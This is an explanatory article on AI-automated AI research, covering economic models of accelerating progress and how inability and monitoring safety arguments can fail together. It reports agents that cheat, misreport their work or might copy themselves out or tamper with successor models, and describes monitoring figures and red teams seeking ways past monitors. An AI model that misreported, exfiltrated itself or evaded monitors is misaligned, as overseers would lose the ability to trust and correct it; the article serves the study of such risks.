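# AI-driven research acceleration and the joint failure of capability limits and monitoring

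## What automated AI research is, and the two arguments for its safety

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing which ideas to test. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already do much of this work with their own models. If automation speeds up research enough, years of progress could happen in months, and the people who test and guard the models would have only those months to do their work. Developers often give two reasons why the practice is safe: the models cannot yet run AI research by themselves, and monitoring would catch them if they misbehaved. Either reason might fail without much harm if the other held, but it would be worse if both failed together.

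### How a frontier model gets made

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. To train it, a company gathers text, code and other data, then uses thousands of specialised chips to run a program that repeatedly adjusts the values until the network predicts the data well. In further training, the model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems, and the program strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

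Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a large training run takes three months or more. It also uses a great deal of compute, the computing power a company needs to train models, run them and carry out experiments. Mistakes are expensive, so most of the research happens beforehand and at small scale. For example, researchers might think of a better way to filter the data, write the code and test the filter on a small model. They then have to read the result, guess whether the gain will hold at full scale, and decide whether to use the filter in the large run or spend the compute on another idea.

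Research engineers and research scientists do most of this work at the leading companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Engineers write the code, watch experiments for crashes, fix bugs and build datasets. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and allocate compute. The report ranks the tasks roughly by how hard they look to automate, from easiest to hardest: engineering, conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and strategy and leadership, which means setting the direction of a whole programme. Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for the last two, and they warn that evidence of AI doing that work may not appear until shortly before AI can do all of it.

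AI systems now do much of the lower-level work in AI research. According to the *Technical primer* published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 30 November 2026, AI agents (systems that take many actions in a row towards a goal) write and run code, fix research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, AI also proposes ideas and tests them. The institute says people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results deserve more work.

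The fullest company figures, from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), fit this picture. Anthropic graded research tasks on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to a Chinese news report on the release, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic's model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude leads a task when it does most of the work from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. It was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work and fully autonomous in none of it. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and separate copies of Claude assigned the grades. The 26% is therefore a model's estimate of its own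 share, so the exact number is less trustworthy than the upward trend.

People still do the highest-level research work partly because AI systems are unreliable. Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks and misreport what they have done, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging problems that the company's experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gives a more basic reason. It finds that AI systems improve themselves most where there is a strong check on the result, as when a program can confirm that code runs or that a proof holds. Choosing a research direction also involves deciding what is worth checking, and these checks do not help with that.

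### Automation and the closed loop

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones, with little or no human work. The AI Security Institute uses the term only for full automation, while the philosopher Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, also applies it to cases where humans still do almost all the work. The narrow sense is more useful for safety questions because it allows for a case that the broad sense hides, in which a company's research already runs much faster than before but the company can truthfully deny having recursive self-improvement.

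Suppose a team needs ten weeks to test an idea: six for coding and debugging, two for waiting on experiments, and two for deciding what to try and what the results mean. If agents cut the coding to one week, the total falls to five weeks, and the team can test twice as many ideas a year while people still make every decision. Even if coding took no time, the other four weeks would remain, so the team could work at most two and a half times as fast unless the waiting or deciding also got shorter. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Some experts at the Georgetown workshop expected such limits to keep progress at a manageable pace, while others expected faster progress to gradually remove them. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the dispute in advance, because each side can explain away the other's evidence.

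Human involvement can also decrease gradually. Chen and colleagues distinguish systems in which a person reviews each change from systems that accept changes based on an automatic signal, leaving people only to audit the outcomes and decide on deployment. Nearly all the work in their survey is of the second kind. In a fully closed loop, the system would generate, check and apply its own improvements without human review.

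In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could set off an "intelligence explosion" in which each machine designed a superior successor. He added the condition, quoted in *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026), that the first such machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

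### Two reasons to think it safe

Good's condition is now a practical problem for companies, and it arises before they sell anything. Internal deployment is a company's use of its own model, often before release or without any release. Toner and colleagues found that researchers often start working with new models before the public can. Chan and colleagues add that a company could automate much of its research without outsiders noticing, and that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover internal deployment or do not specify which indicators companies must report. For now, it is largely up to the company to judge whether its internal use is safe.

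One way to set out such a judgement is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Industries such as nuclear power and rail used safety cases long before AI companies did. The setting matters because a model that is harmless as a customer-service assistant may be dangerous if it has permission to edit the code that trains its successor.

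A company might let thousands of AI agents work on its next model. That number is modest, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's present compute could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers if AI reached expert level at today's running costs. The agents would change the training code, launch experiments, check one another's results and write the summaries that staff use to decide what to do next. If training had given some of them aims that nobody at the company intended, one of those agents might try to copy itself to computers outside the company, or tamper with the next model so that the unwanted aims carry over. Ord points out that a single agent could corrupt every later generation this way. The company might still think itself safe, for two reasons.

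The inability argument is that a model is not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, whatever its aims. Our company would say that lasting damage requires a long, difficult project with no human help, and that its agents get stuck when it tries them on long projects. This argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing the agents' aims, which are hard to establish. But the agents' work is meant to produce a more capable model, so tests of this spring's agents may reveal little about next spring's. The usual evidence also doesn't cover every way a model could cause damage. Anthropic's finding that Claude did none of the measured work with full autonomy bears on whether Claude could build a successor alone, but sabotaging a successor that people are already building might take much less skill.

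The monitoring argument holds that the company would catch a misbehaving model and stop it in time. It allows that the agents may be capable of harm, provided that a person or a system is watching them. IT之家 reports that a live system at Anthropic checks agents' actions before they take effect, and that in August 2026 it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000. Another system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which roughly 50 go to a person. Software therefore does nearly all of the monitoring, and Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight of AI by AI an unsolved problem. The figures show that the monitors run and intervene, but they don't measure how much the monitors miss, which the argument depends on. Reviewing records afterwards also can't undo what an agent has already done, so it may not catch misbehavior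 in time.

### Why joint failure is the question

A company that relies on both arguments has a two-layer safety case. Other fields use the same reasoning. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reports that AI developers are adopting it as "defence in depth". Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes the usual diagram, a stack of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a safeguard with holes in it, and a danger gets through only where the holes line up.

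How much protection the two arguments give together depends on whether they fail for unrelated reasons. A fault in the logging software might disable the company's monitoring for a week, but the agents would be as limited as before. An unexpected jump in the agents' abilities might overturn the inability argument while a good monitor kept working. If such failures are independent, the company is in serious trouble only when both happen in the same period, which can be far less likely than either one. But some events or conditions would defeat both arguments, and against those, having two arguments may give hardly more protection than having one.

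Faster research could be such a cause. Suppose the company tests its agents every three months and believes they are six months of ordinary progress away from being dangerous. At the old pace, the next test comes with three months to spare. If research now runs four times as fast, the six months of progress take six weeks, and the agents pass the danger point about halfway to the next test. By then they have made what used to be a year's progress. The company validated its monitors against earlier, weaker agents, and the staff who review the flags have more work and less time for each piece. Partial automation is enough to cause this, even without a closed loop, if it speeds up research and the checks don't change.

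The numbers are invented, but several authors describe the same mechanism. The AI Security Institute warns that a speed-up could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks, and develop and test safeguards. This warning applies to both safety arguments. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer results that humans can follow and to leave less time to review them, and they expect competition to push companies towards it anyway. Ord thinks acceleration would probably favour the processes that create risk over those that reduce it, because faster coding does not speed up deliberation within a company or understanding in society.

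One reasonable reply is that the agents that speed up capability research could also speed up safety research, build better monitors and run capability tests every week. Chan and colleagues allow for this possibility, and in the example, weekly tests would restore much of the lost warning. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether checking can speed up along with the research it checks. That seems plausible for tests that a machine can run and score. It seems less plausible where a person must understand what the agents did, or where agents the company does not yet trust would build the monitors that watch them.

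### How things stood in December 2026

At the start of December 2026, AI research was not fully automated, and people still chose its directions. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) concluded that progress had outrun several practices for managing risk and overseeing the most capable systems, and that risks were now emerging during development itself. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI able to build itself without human control was bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point". *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* (Woollacott, 2026) traces his remarks to the Institute's research on how long a cybersecurity task AI can complete unaided. The doubling time for that length had fallen from eight months to under five by February 2026,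 and the strongest models since then have improved faster still. The trend covers only one dangerous skill and does not show how much of the acceleration came from AI's own contribution to the research.

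## Economic models of faster AI progress

How much warning a company gets depends partly on how fast its research can go once AI does most of it. Nobody has yet handed a whole research programme to AI, so there is no record to extrapolate from. Economists and forecasters have instead used a standard model of innovation, which Charles Jones published in 1995, to study what happens when AI begins to do the research that improves AI.

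### How the feedback loop works

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy example. One AI researcher on a fixed set of chips writes one paper a month, and after two papers the software is efficient enough to run two AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency requires six papers and the one after that requires 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

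Suppose instead that the second doubling takes only three papers. Two researchers finish those in a month and a half, each later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and all the doublings together fit within eight months. Good ideas get harder to find in both versions, but the workforce also doubles each time, so doublings speed up if the work each one requires grows by less than a factor of two and slow down if it grows by more.

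Jones's model puts this into an equation. Let S stand for the quality of AI software, which in this literature covers everything that improves AI apart from more compute, such as algorithms, training data and the tools around a model. Let L stand for research labour. Then:

growth rate of S = a × L^λ × S^(−β)

The constant a sets the scale. λ (lambda) is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so doubling their number less than doubles the pace. β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as software gets better. While humans do the research, S grows steadily only if companies keep adding researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that industries from agriculture to semiconductors have followed this pattern.

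Automation ties L to S. On a fixed stock of compute, software that is twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to S and the equation becomes:

growth rate of S = constant × S^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, and slows down if λ is smaller. Forecasters usually express this as a ratio, r = λ/β, with the dividing line at 1. The ratio is also the number of times software doubles each time the total research effort ever spent on it doubles.

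If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.3, r equals 2. Each doubling of S multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.3, or 1.23, so the next doubling takes 0.81 times as long. If the first takes four months, the second takes 3.2 months and the third 2.6. The total never exceeds about 21 months, so the model allows unlimited doublings within that time. A real system would accelerate only until it reached a physical limit, such as the maximum useful work a given chip can do.

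If λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold improvement, then take about four years and eight months, compared with less than 19 months in the accelerating case.

Progress could still be fast with r below 1, because full automation would also suddenly increase the amount of research labour. Eth and Davidson consider a case where this increase has cut the first doubling to one month and r is only 0.7. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they compare very roughly with what companies were gaining each year from better software and more chips combined. A company relying on a safety margin of a few months could use it up even while progress was slowing.

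### Adding experiments

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Models commonly account for this by multiplying labour and compute, each raised to its own exponent. If the pace of progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45, ten times the labour on the same compute gives 10^0.55, or about 3.5, times the pace. Labour uplift, the extra work each researcher gets done with AI, is therefore larger than the research acceleration it causes. In *Notes* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa considers it plausible that coding agents have doubled what Anthropic's researchers get done. If they have, the formula gives about 1.5 times the pace.

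Davidson and Houlden (2025), in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, multiply labour and compute in this way, then raise the result to the power λ to allow for duplication. This multiplies r by labour's exponent. In the example with λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, a labour exponent of 0.55 lowers r from 2 to 1.1. Each doubling then takes 98% as long as the one before, and the 21 months become about 16 years. Progress may therefore take a long time to become fast even if r is above 1.

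In the formula that multiplies labour by compute, extra labour can always make up for missing compute, although each further gain takes more labour than the last. This may overstate how well labour can replace compute. Suppose every idea needs a test on real chips, and thought cannot replace the test. A laboratory with enough chips for 100 tests a month then makes at most 100 tests' worth of progress a month, whether it has a thousand researchers or a billion.

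Economists cover the ground between these extremes with a formula in which a parameter ρ (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* applies it to AI research, with both inputs equally important at the start:

progress = (½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here C is compute, and both L and C start at 1. When ρ is negative, the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows, and progress cannot exceed 2^(−1/ρ) times its starting speed. This cap is 2 times the starting speed at ρ = −1, about 6 times at −0.4 and 32 times at −0.2. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the multiplied one and the cap disappears. A cap stops the feedback loop even when r is high, because ideas keep getting harder to find after extra researchers have stopped helping.

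### Estimates of r and the forecasts built on them

When software improves at a steady rate, the two forces in Jones's equation must balance, and r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Researchers can therefore estimate r from historical data. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of programmers and computer science graduates, and get an r of about 4. They take the other values below from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

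| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider computer vision the most relevant of Epoch's fields, but the estimate for it runs from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, which includes values on both sides of the dividing line. The estimate also uses the number of researchers to measure research effort, although their average quality may have changed. Allowing for gains that efficiency figures miss, Eth and Davidson put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a world with fixed hardware, because all the historical gains came while compute was growing quickly.

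Davidson and Houlden settle on 1.2, an estimate that relies heavily on judgement. They start from the 1.4 for computer vision and double it because more efficient training also produces more capable models, which help research more than extra copies of the old ones would. Improvements made after the main training run raise the figure to about 4. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer collect the easy gains that come with each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen by 2030. The later adjustments scale with the earlier ones, so leaving out only the doubling would give about 0.6. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both outcomes.

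Their forecast also depends on how much full automation speeds up software progress at the start. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their formula, having 30 times as many researchers speeds up progress only 2.8 times, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. Thinking 30 times as fast speeds it up 5.5 times, for a combined speed-up of about 15 times. Their surveys of AI researchers gave estimates between 10 and 28 times. To be cautious, they chose a median of 8 times, with a range of 2 to 32. In the simulation, r falls as software improves and reaches zero at a final limit, which they place between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away.

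About 60% of the paper's simulated runs fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about 20% fit more than ten years into the same period. In around 40% of the runs, three years of progress took four months or less. A year of progress here means what software and compute together produce in a year at recent rates. The paper credits software with half of that, so three years of progress requires six years' worth of software improvement. For comparison, the paper cites the three years between GPT-2 and the first ChatGPT.

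The 60% figure applies only if a company has already automated all its AI research. It also assumes no pauses for people to understand what the AI systems have found, check that it is safe or assess the legal risk. Careful oversight would cause such pauses, so a company could change the forecast by accepting them. However, the simulation also keeps compute constant, and real companies would probably keep adding chips.

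Chip design and production could also form feedback loops. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives the software loop alone about a 50% chance of sustaining acceleration, AI-designed chip technology about 65%, and automated chip production about 80%. Because the loops' r values add together, the estimate for all three combined is about 90%. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models such connections between sectors. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere led to growth without limit within six years. But a loop that depends on building factories should be slower to start than one that depends on code, and easier for outsiders to see.

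### How strong the loop is now

The Forethought models begin after full automation. In a paper that first appeared in July 2026, Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration" while humans still do much of the work. This means that AI progress would keep getting faster even if companies stopped adding researchers and compute. It requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1: r, how much more capable models become when algorithms improve, and how much more research gets done when models become more capable. With full automation and no compute bottleneck, better software raises research effort one for one, so only r matters.

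The model measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on one scale. Algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year, so the model sets r at 1. On the historical trend, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. The loop sustains itself if those points in turn double research effort, which requires each point to raise effort by roughly 15%.

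Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain is 9% per point. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model, and Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI lets them do about four times as much. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it covers only people's tasks, which are just part of what research needs. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

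The gap between 9% and the 15% threshold does not rule out a self-sustaining loop. The 9% is an average, and if the whole gain had come in the last eight points, the rate over those points would be about 17%. The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling each year, but they also list an estimate by Anson Ho of Epoch AI of tenfold a year when every stage of training is counted. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be self-sustaining. However, if research inputs are growing much faster than threefold a year, r is lower and the threshold is higher. There is some evidence for this, as OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for coding grew a hundredfold in six months.

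Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the paper's nine authors, call the calibration "very loose" in a METR note with the same title. They are least certain about the link between better models and the pace of algorithmic research, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Where the loop could break

The most common objection is that compute will run short. According to Davidson, researchers at Epoch AI took a ρ of about −0.4 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that an acceleration from software alone would fizzle out before efficiency improved tenfold. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further. For simplicity, it treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress, so adding automated researchers would not speed that progress up.

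There is little direct evidence from AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well labour and compute replace each other at AI companies. In its baseline model the two are strong substitutes, but in a second model that allows for the growing size of experiments at the frontier, labour can hardly replace compute at all. The result depends on whether small experiments can stand in for large ones. As an example where they did, Eth and Davidson cite OpenAI's prediction of some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. It is less clear how many new algorithms behave so predictably.

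Davidson replies that the scarce input is experiments, and that better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can argue that only experiments close to the size of the largest models matter, and that their number would stay fixed. Davidson responds that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. He also doubts that factory data apply, because they describe adding workers rather than making them smarter, and cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labour to capital.

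Davidson guesses that ρ is between −0.2 and zero. He thinks values in this range would make little difference until labour had grown by about five orders of magnitude, but the formula gives a larger difference well before then. At a thousand times today's labour, the speed-up is about 10 times with ρ at −0.2 and about 32 times with ρ at zero. His guess also rests partly on his judgement that a cap on the speed-up below ten times is implausible, which is close to what the sceptics dispute. He puts the chance of a hundred-thousandfold gain in effective training compute within a year, without more hardware, at 10% to 40%.

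Ryan Greenblatt objects to the formula itself. Applied to a company with today's chips and a single slow researcher, a ρ of −0.4 would imply that no amount of extra talent could speed it up more than a few times, although real companies already work far faster than one slow person could. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use such comparisons to argue more broadly that anyone who expects a company with fewer and slower researchers but the same compute to make much less progress should also expect one with many fast researchers to make much more. This is a good reason to distrust a low cap on the speedup calculated from an arbitrary starting point. It doesn't rule out a cap, because a company could be short of researchers at a tenth of its present staff and short of chips at ten times its present staff.

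The equation already accounts for ideas getting harder to find, through β, but r might fall faster than forecasters assume. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that several observers see AI taking only the low-hanging fruit. If those observers are right, early gains would be a poor guide to later ones.

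Davidson and Houlden argue that AI training could become much more efficient before it reaches its limits. A human learns over a lifetime with the equivalent of perhaps 10^24 computing operations, whereas they suppose that training the first fully automated researcher might take 10^28. On those figures, AI training could improve by four orders of magnitude before it matched the efficiency of human learning, and they see room for further gains beyond that. Returns could still fall long before AI reaches the limit, though, and they name this as one of their least certain inputs.

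Training time looks like a firmer obstacle. If each new model needs three months of training, a company can make at most four generations a year, however clever its researchers are. Eth and Davidson propose using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training. After a thirtyfold improvement in training efficiency, a company could make the run three times shorter and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model. When Davidson and Houlden included this tradeoff in their simulation, the chance of making three years' progress in one year barely changed. Their result depends on training runs continuing to get shorter. Some gains, such as those from better tools around an existing model, need no new training run.

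A more recent objection concerns λ. In the standard model, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion at any scale, so a large enough team could produce any amount of progress in ten minutes. Trammell (2026) finds this implausible in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, because some steps must wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can divide the work and combine what they learn. He therefore adds a ceiling on how much simultaneous research a company can use, which rises as its methods of coordination improve. The usual result holds if the ceiling rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, but if it rises more slowly, an explosion comes later or not at all, even with r above 1.

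Trammell expects AI systems to be easier to coordinate than people, since copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and records immediately. They could also become more intelligent, which his ceiling on numbers does not prevent. He still thinks automated research would probably produce a technological explosion, so his argument mainly weakens forecasts of its timing.

Finally, the loop may improve only some of the things AI progress depends on. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute use is split equally between two processes. If AI can improve only one of them, even perfecting it would at most double overall efficiency. They therefore expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves whatever is easy to check and then stalls until it can help with the rest. Better algorithms might also have little effect on wider abilities if those depend on data that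 better code cannot supply. But Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a spurt could spread, for example if a system optimising benchmark scores discovered a much more efficient way to learn.

### What the models leave out, and what could settle the dispute

Most of these models reduce AI's abilities to one number, so they can't show which dangerous skill would appear first, or whether a model able to speed up research could also sabotage it. They also don't independently predict when full automation will happen. Davidson and Houlden tried a version in which AI's contribution builds up over five years, but they chose that length themselves. The models are better at showing which assumptions matter. For instance, they make it hard to argue that the growing difficulty of finding new ideas must by itself prevent an acceleration, or that full automation must by itself cause one.

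Experts at the Georgetown workshop disagreed about more than the value of r. Toner and colleagues describe four scenarios: a productivity boost that compounds from 20% to a thousandfold, one that fizzles out, one that stops at tasks AI cannot do, and an "expanding pie", in which progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only humans can do. In that last scenario, research may go very fast while people remain central to it. All four could produce similar data for a long time, so the dispute is hard to settle in advance.

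Toner and colleagues give the example of a model that struggles to use a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expects slow progress sees a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expects fast progress sees poor software tools that a company will soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, the person expecting fast progress sees momentum, while the person expecting slow progress suspects that those tasks were the easy ones to specify and check. Participants still wanted better indicators, such as whether researchers keep moving to new kinds of work as AI takes over the old ones, which would support the expanding pie. Another indicator was how much compute a company needs to reach a fixed level of performance in training. If that amount fell faster, it would be a direct sign of research acceleration.

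Experiments could narrow some of the disagreement. Trammell suggests having increasingly large groups of AI agents work on one defined problem for a fixed time, to see at what size they begin to duplicate one another's work. Cunningham and colleagues would like companies to give teams random amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. Since that is expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Even good answers would describe research at roughly its present scale, whereas the forecasts concern hundreds of times as much labour. Some basic facts are also missing. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes on running AI.

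## How two safety arguments combine, and the odds that both fail

Nobody knows how fast AI research will become, so a company has to argue that its models are safe without knowing how long the argument will remain valid. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts such arguments into four kinds: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. Much of the later work on these arguments builds on that paper.

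### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues explain the four kinds of safety argument by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond. The robber may be an infant who cannot walk (inability), or may be capable of stealing it but in jail (control). A robber who is free and able may be firmly committed to obeying the law (trustworthiness). The owner may also trust a reliable security manager who says the diamond is safe (deference).

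An inability argument for AI has to hold even if the model runs on unmonitored servers with plenty of compute. A control argument also relies on the restrictions around the model, so the monitoring argument is one type of control argument. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would behave well even if it had a clear chance to do harm, and a deference argument relies on the judgement of credible AI advisers. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to use these four arguments in this order as AI becomes more capable. They think cautious trustworthiness arguments for advanced AI will probably need fundamental research advances, so companies can use only inability and control arguments for now.

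To build an inability argument, a red team (a group that plays the attacker) lists ways the model could cause a catastrophe. For each one, it picks a safe "proxy task" that the model would have to manage first. If the worry is that a model could earn money and survive on the internet by itself, the proxy task might be to open an account on a website for small paid jobs. A failure could mean that the prompt was poor or that the model held back, so the developer also trains the model on human demonstrations of the task. If the model still fails, the developer concludes that it cannot cause a catastrophe in that way. The developer must also argue that this training would have brought out the ability, that the model will not acquire it later while in use, and that the red team has not missed an easier route.

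A control argument repeats these steps with the restrictions in place. The red team looks for strategies that would get past the monitor, and the developer argues that the model cannot carry them out. Clymer and colleagues accept that control therefore depends on capability tests. A company that counts inability and monitoring as two safeguards may be supporting both with the same kind of test, so one mistake about what the model can do could undermine both.

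A company can also use red-team exercises to estimate how likely its monitoring is to fail. Suppose 1% of attempts succeed, the monitor catches 9%, and the other 90% fail without anyone noticing. If the company shuts its models down at the first catch, the chance that a success comes before a catch is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent, but a model that fails unnoticed may learn something about the monitor. Clymer and colleagues suggest allowing for this by giving the model some practice attempts before the count begins.

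### Criticism from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" but have adopted little of the practice. In older industries, engineers begin the safety case alongside the design and revise it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and a successful test flight is only part of the evidence. AI safety cases mostly ask whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues say that Clymer and colleagues isolate one "deployment window" from the rest of a model's life.

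They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a formality that approves a decision already made. In one framework for AI, they found a claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, with evidence beneath it but no argument connecting the two.

The criticism is a little harsh on Clymer and colleagues, who want auditors to keep checking a safety case and withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. The criticism is stronger for internal deployment, where a model can do damage before anyone has to justify a release. Feakins and colleagues do not have a full replacement, and they expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on systems as unpredictable as frontier AI.

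Another weakness is that engineers usually draw a safety case as a tree, with evidence at the bottom and one main claim at the top, which can hide problems shared by separate branches. In *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025) built an example for a train control system with 42 pieces of evidence. Their software flagged that one reviewer had approved a 29-page report within three hours of its submission, then found that her other approvals covered almost all the verification reports. Doubting all her approvals cut confidence in the main claim by about 68%, although nothing in the tree connected them. The inability and monitoring arguments would also sit on separate branches, even if one team had run the tests behind both.

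### In parallel or in sequence

A company can use the two arguments in parallel, so that both hold today and either would be enough. It can also use them in sequence, relying on capability limits while they last and on monitoring afterwards, which leaves it with only one safeguard at a time.

The two arrangements can look the same in writing. Clymer and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system is likely to be safe if it cannot replicate by itself, or if its developer has secured its weights (the model's adjustable values) and monitors its actions well enough. They offer this rule as the reasoning behind a 2023 Anthropic policy, under which the company would take particular security measures once a model could survive and replicate on the internet. A company could follow such a policy perfectly and never have more than one of these protections in place at a time, even though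 the rule lists both.

Clymer and colleagues mostly describe developers using the two arguments in sequence, turning to control when an inability argument no longer applies. They think inability arguments can be very strong but expect them to stop applying, because a system that could automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some dangerous abilities. A company that can make both arguments today should therefore expect to lose the inability argument.

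Suppose the failures are unrelated, with a 5% chance that the inability argument is false while the company relies on it and a 10% chance that the monitoring argument is. If the arguments work in parallel, the company is unprotected only if both fail, and the chance of that is 0.5%. If they work in sequence, either failure leaves the company unprotected, and the chance of at least one is 14.5%.

These figures leave out the added risk of switching from the inability argument to monitoring. The company has to notice when a model is about to become capable of the dangerous tasks, and it needs a monitor that works on that model from the first day. It may test too late, or it may have tried the monitor only on weaker models. For early warning, Clymer and colleagues recommend testing easier versions of the dangerous tasks, which a model should pass well before it can do the real ones. Faster research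 shortens this warning, because models progress from the easier tasks to the real ones sooner.

A company could also run the monitor at full strength long before the monitor is needed. The two arguments would then be parallel for a while, and ordinary faults in the monitor would show up. However, the monitor's good record from that period would come from models that could not seriously challenge it.

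### The arithmetic of joint failure

For arguments in parallel, let A be the inability argument and B the monitoring argument. Then:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The last term is easy to get wrong. It is the chance that monitoring fails in a world where the model has already turned out to be more capable than the company thought, which may be much higher than the chance that monitoring fails in general. With 5% for A and 10% for B, the possibilities include:

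| How the failures are related | Chance that B fails once A has failed | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10% | 0.5% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | about 49% | about 2.5% |
| B always fails when A does | 100% | 5% |

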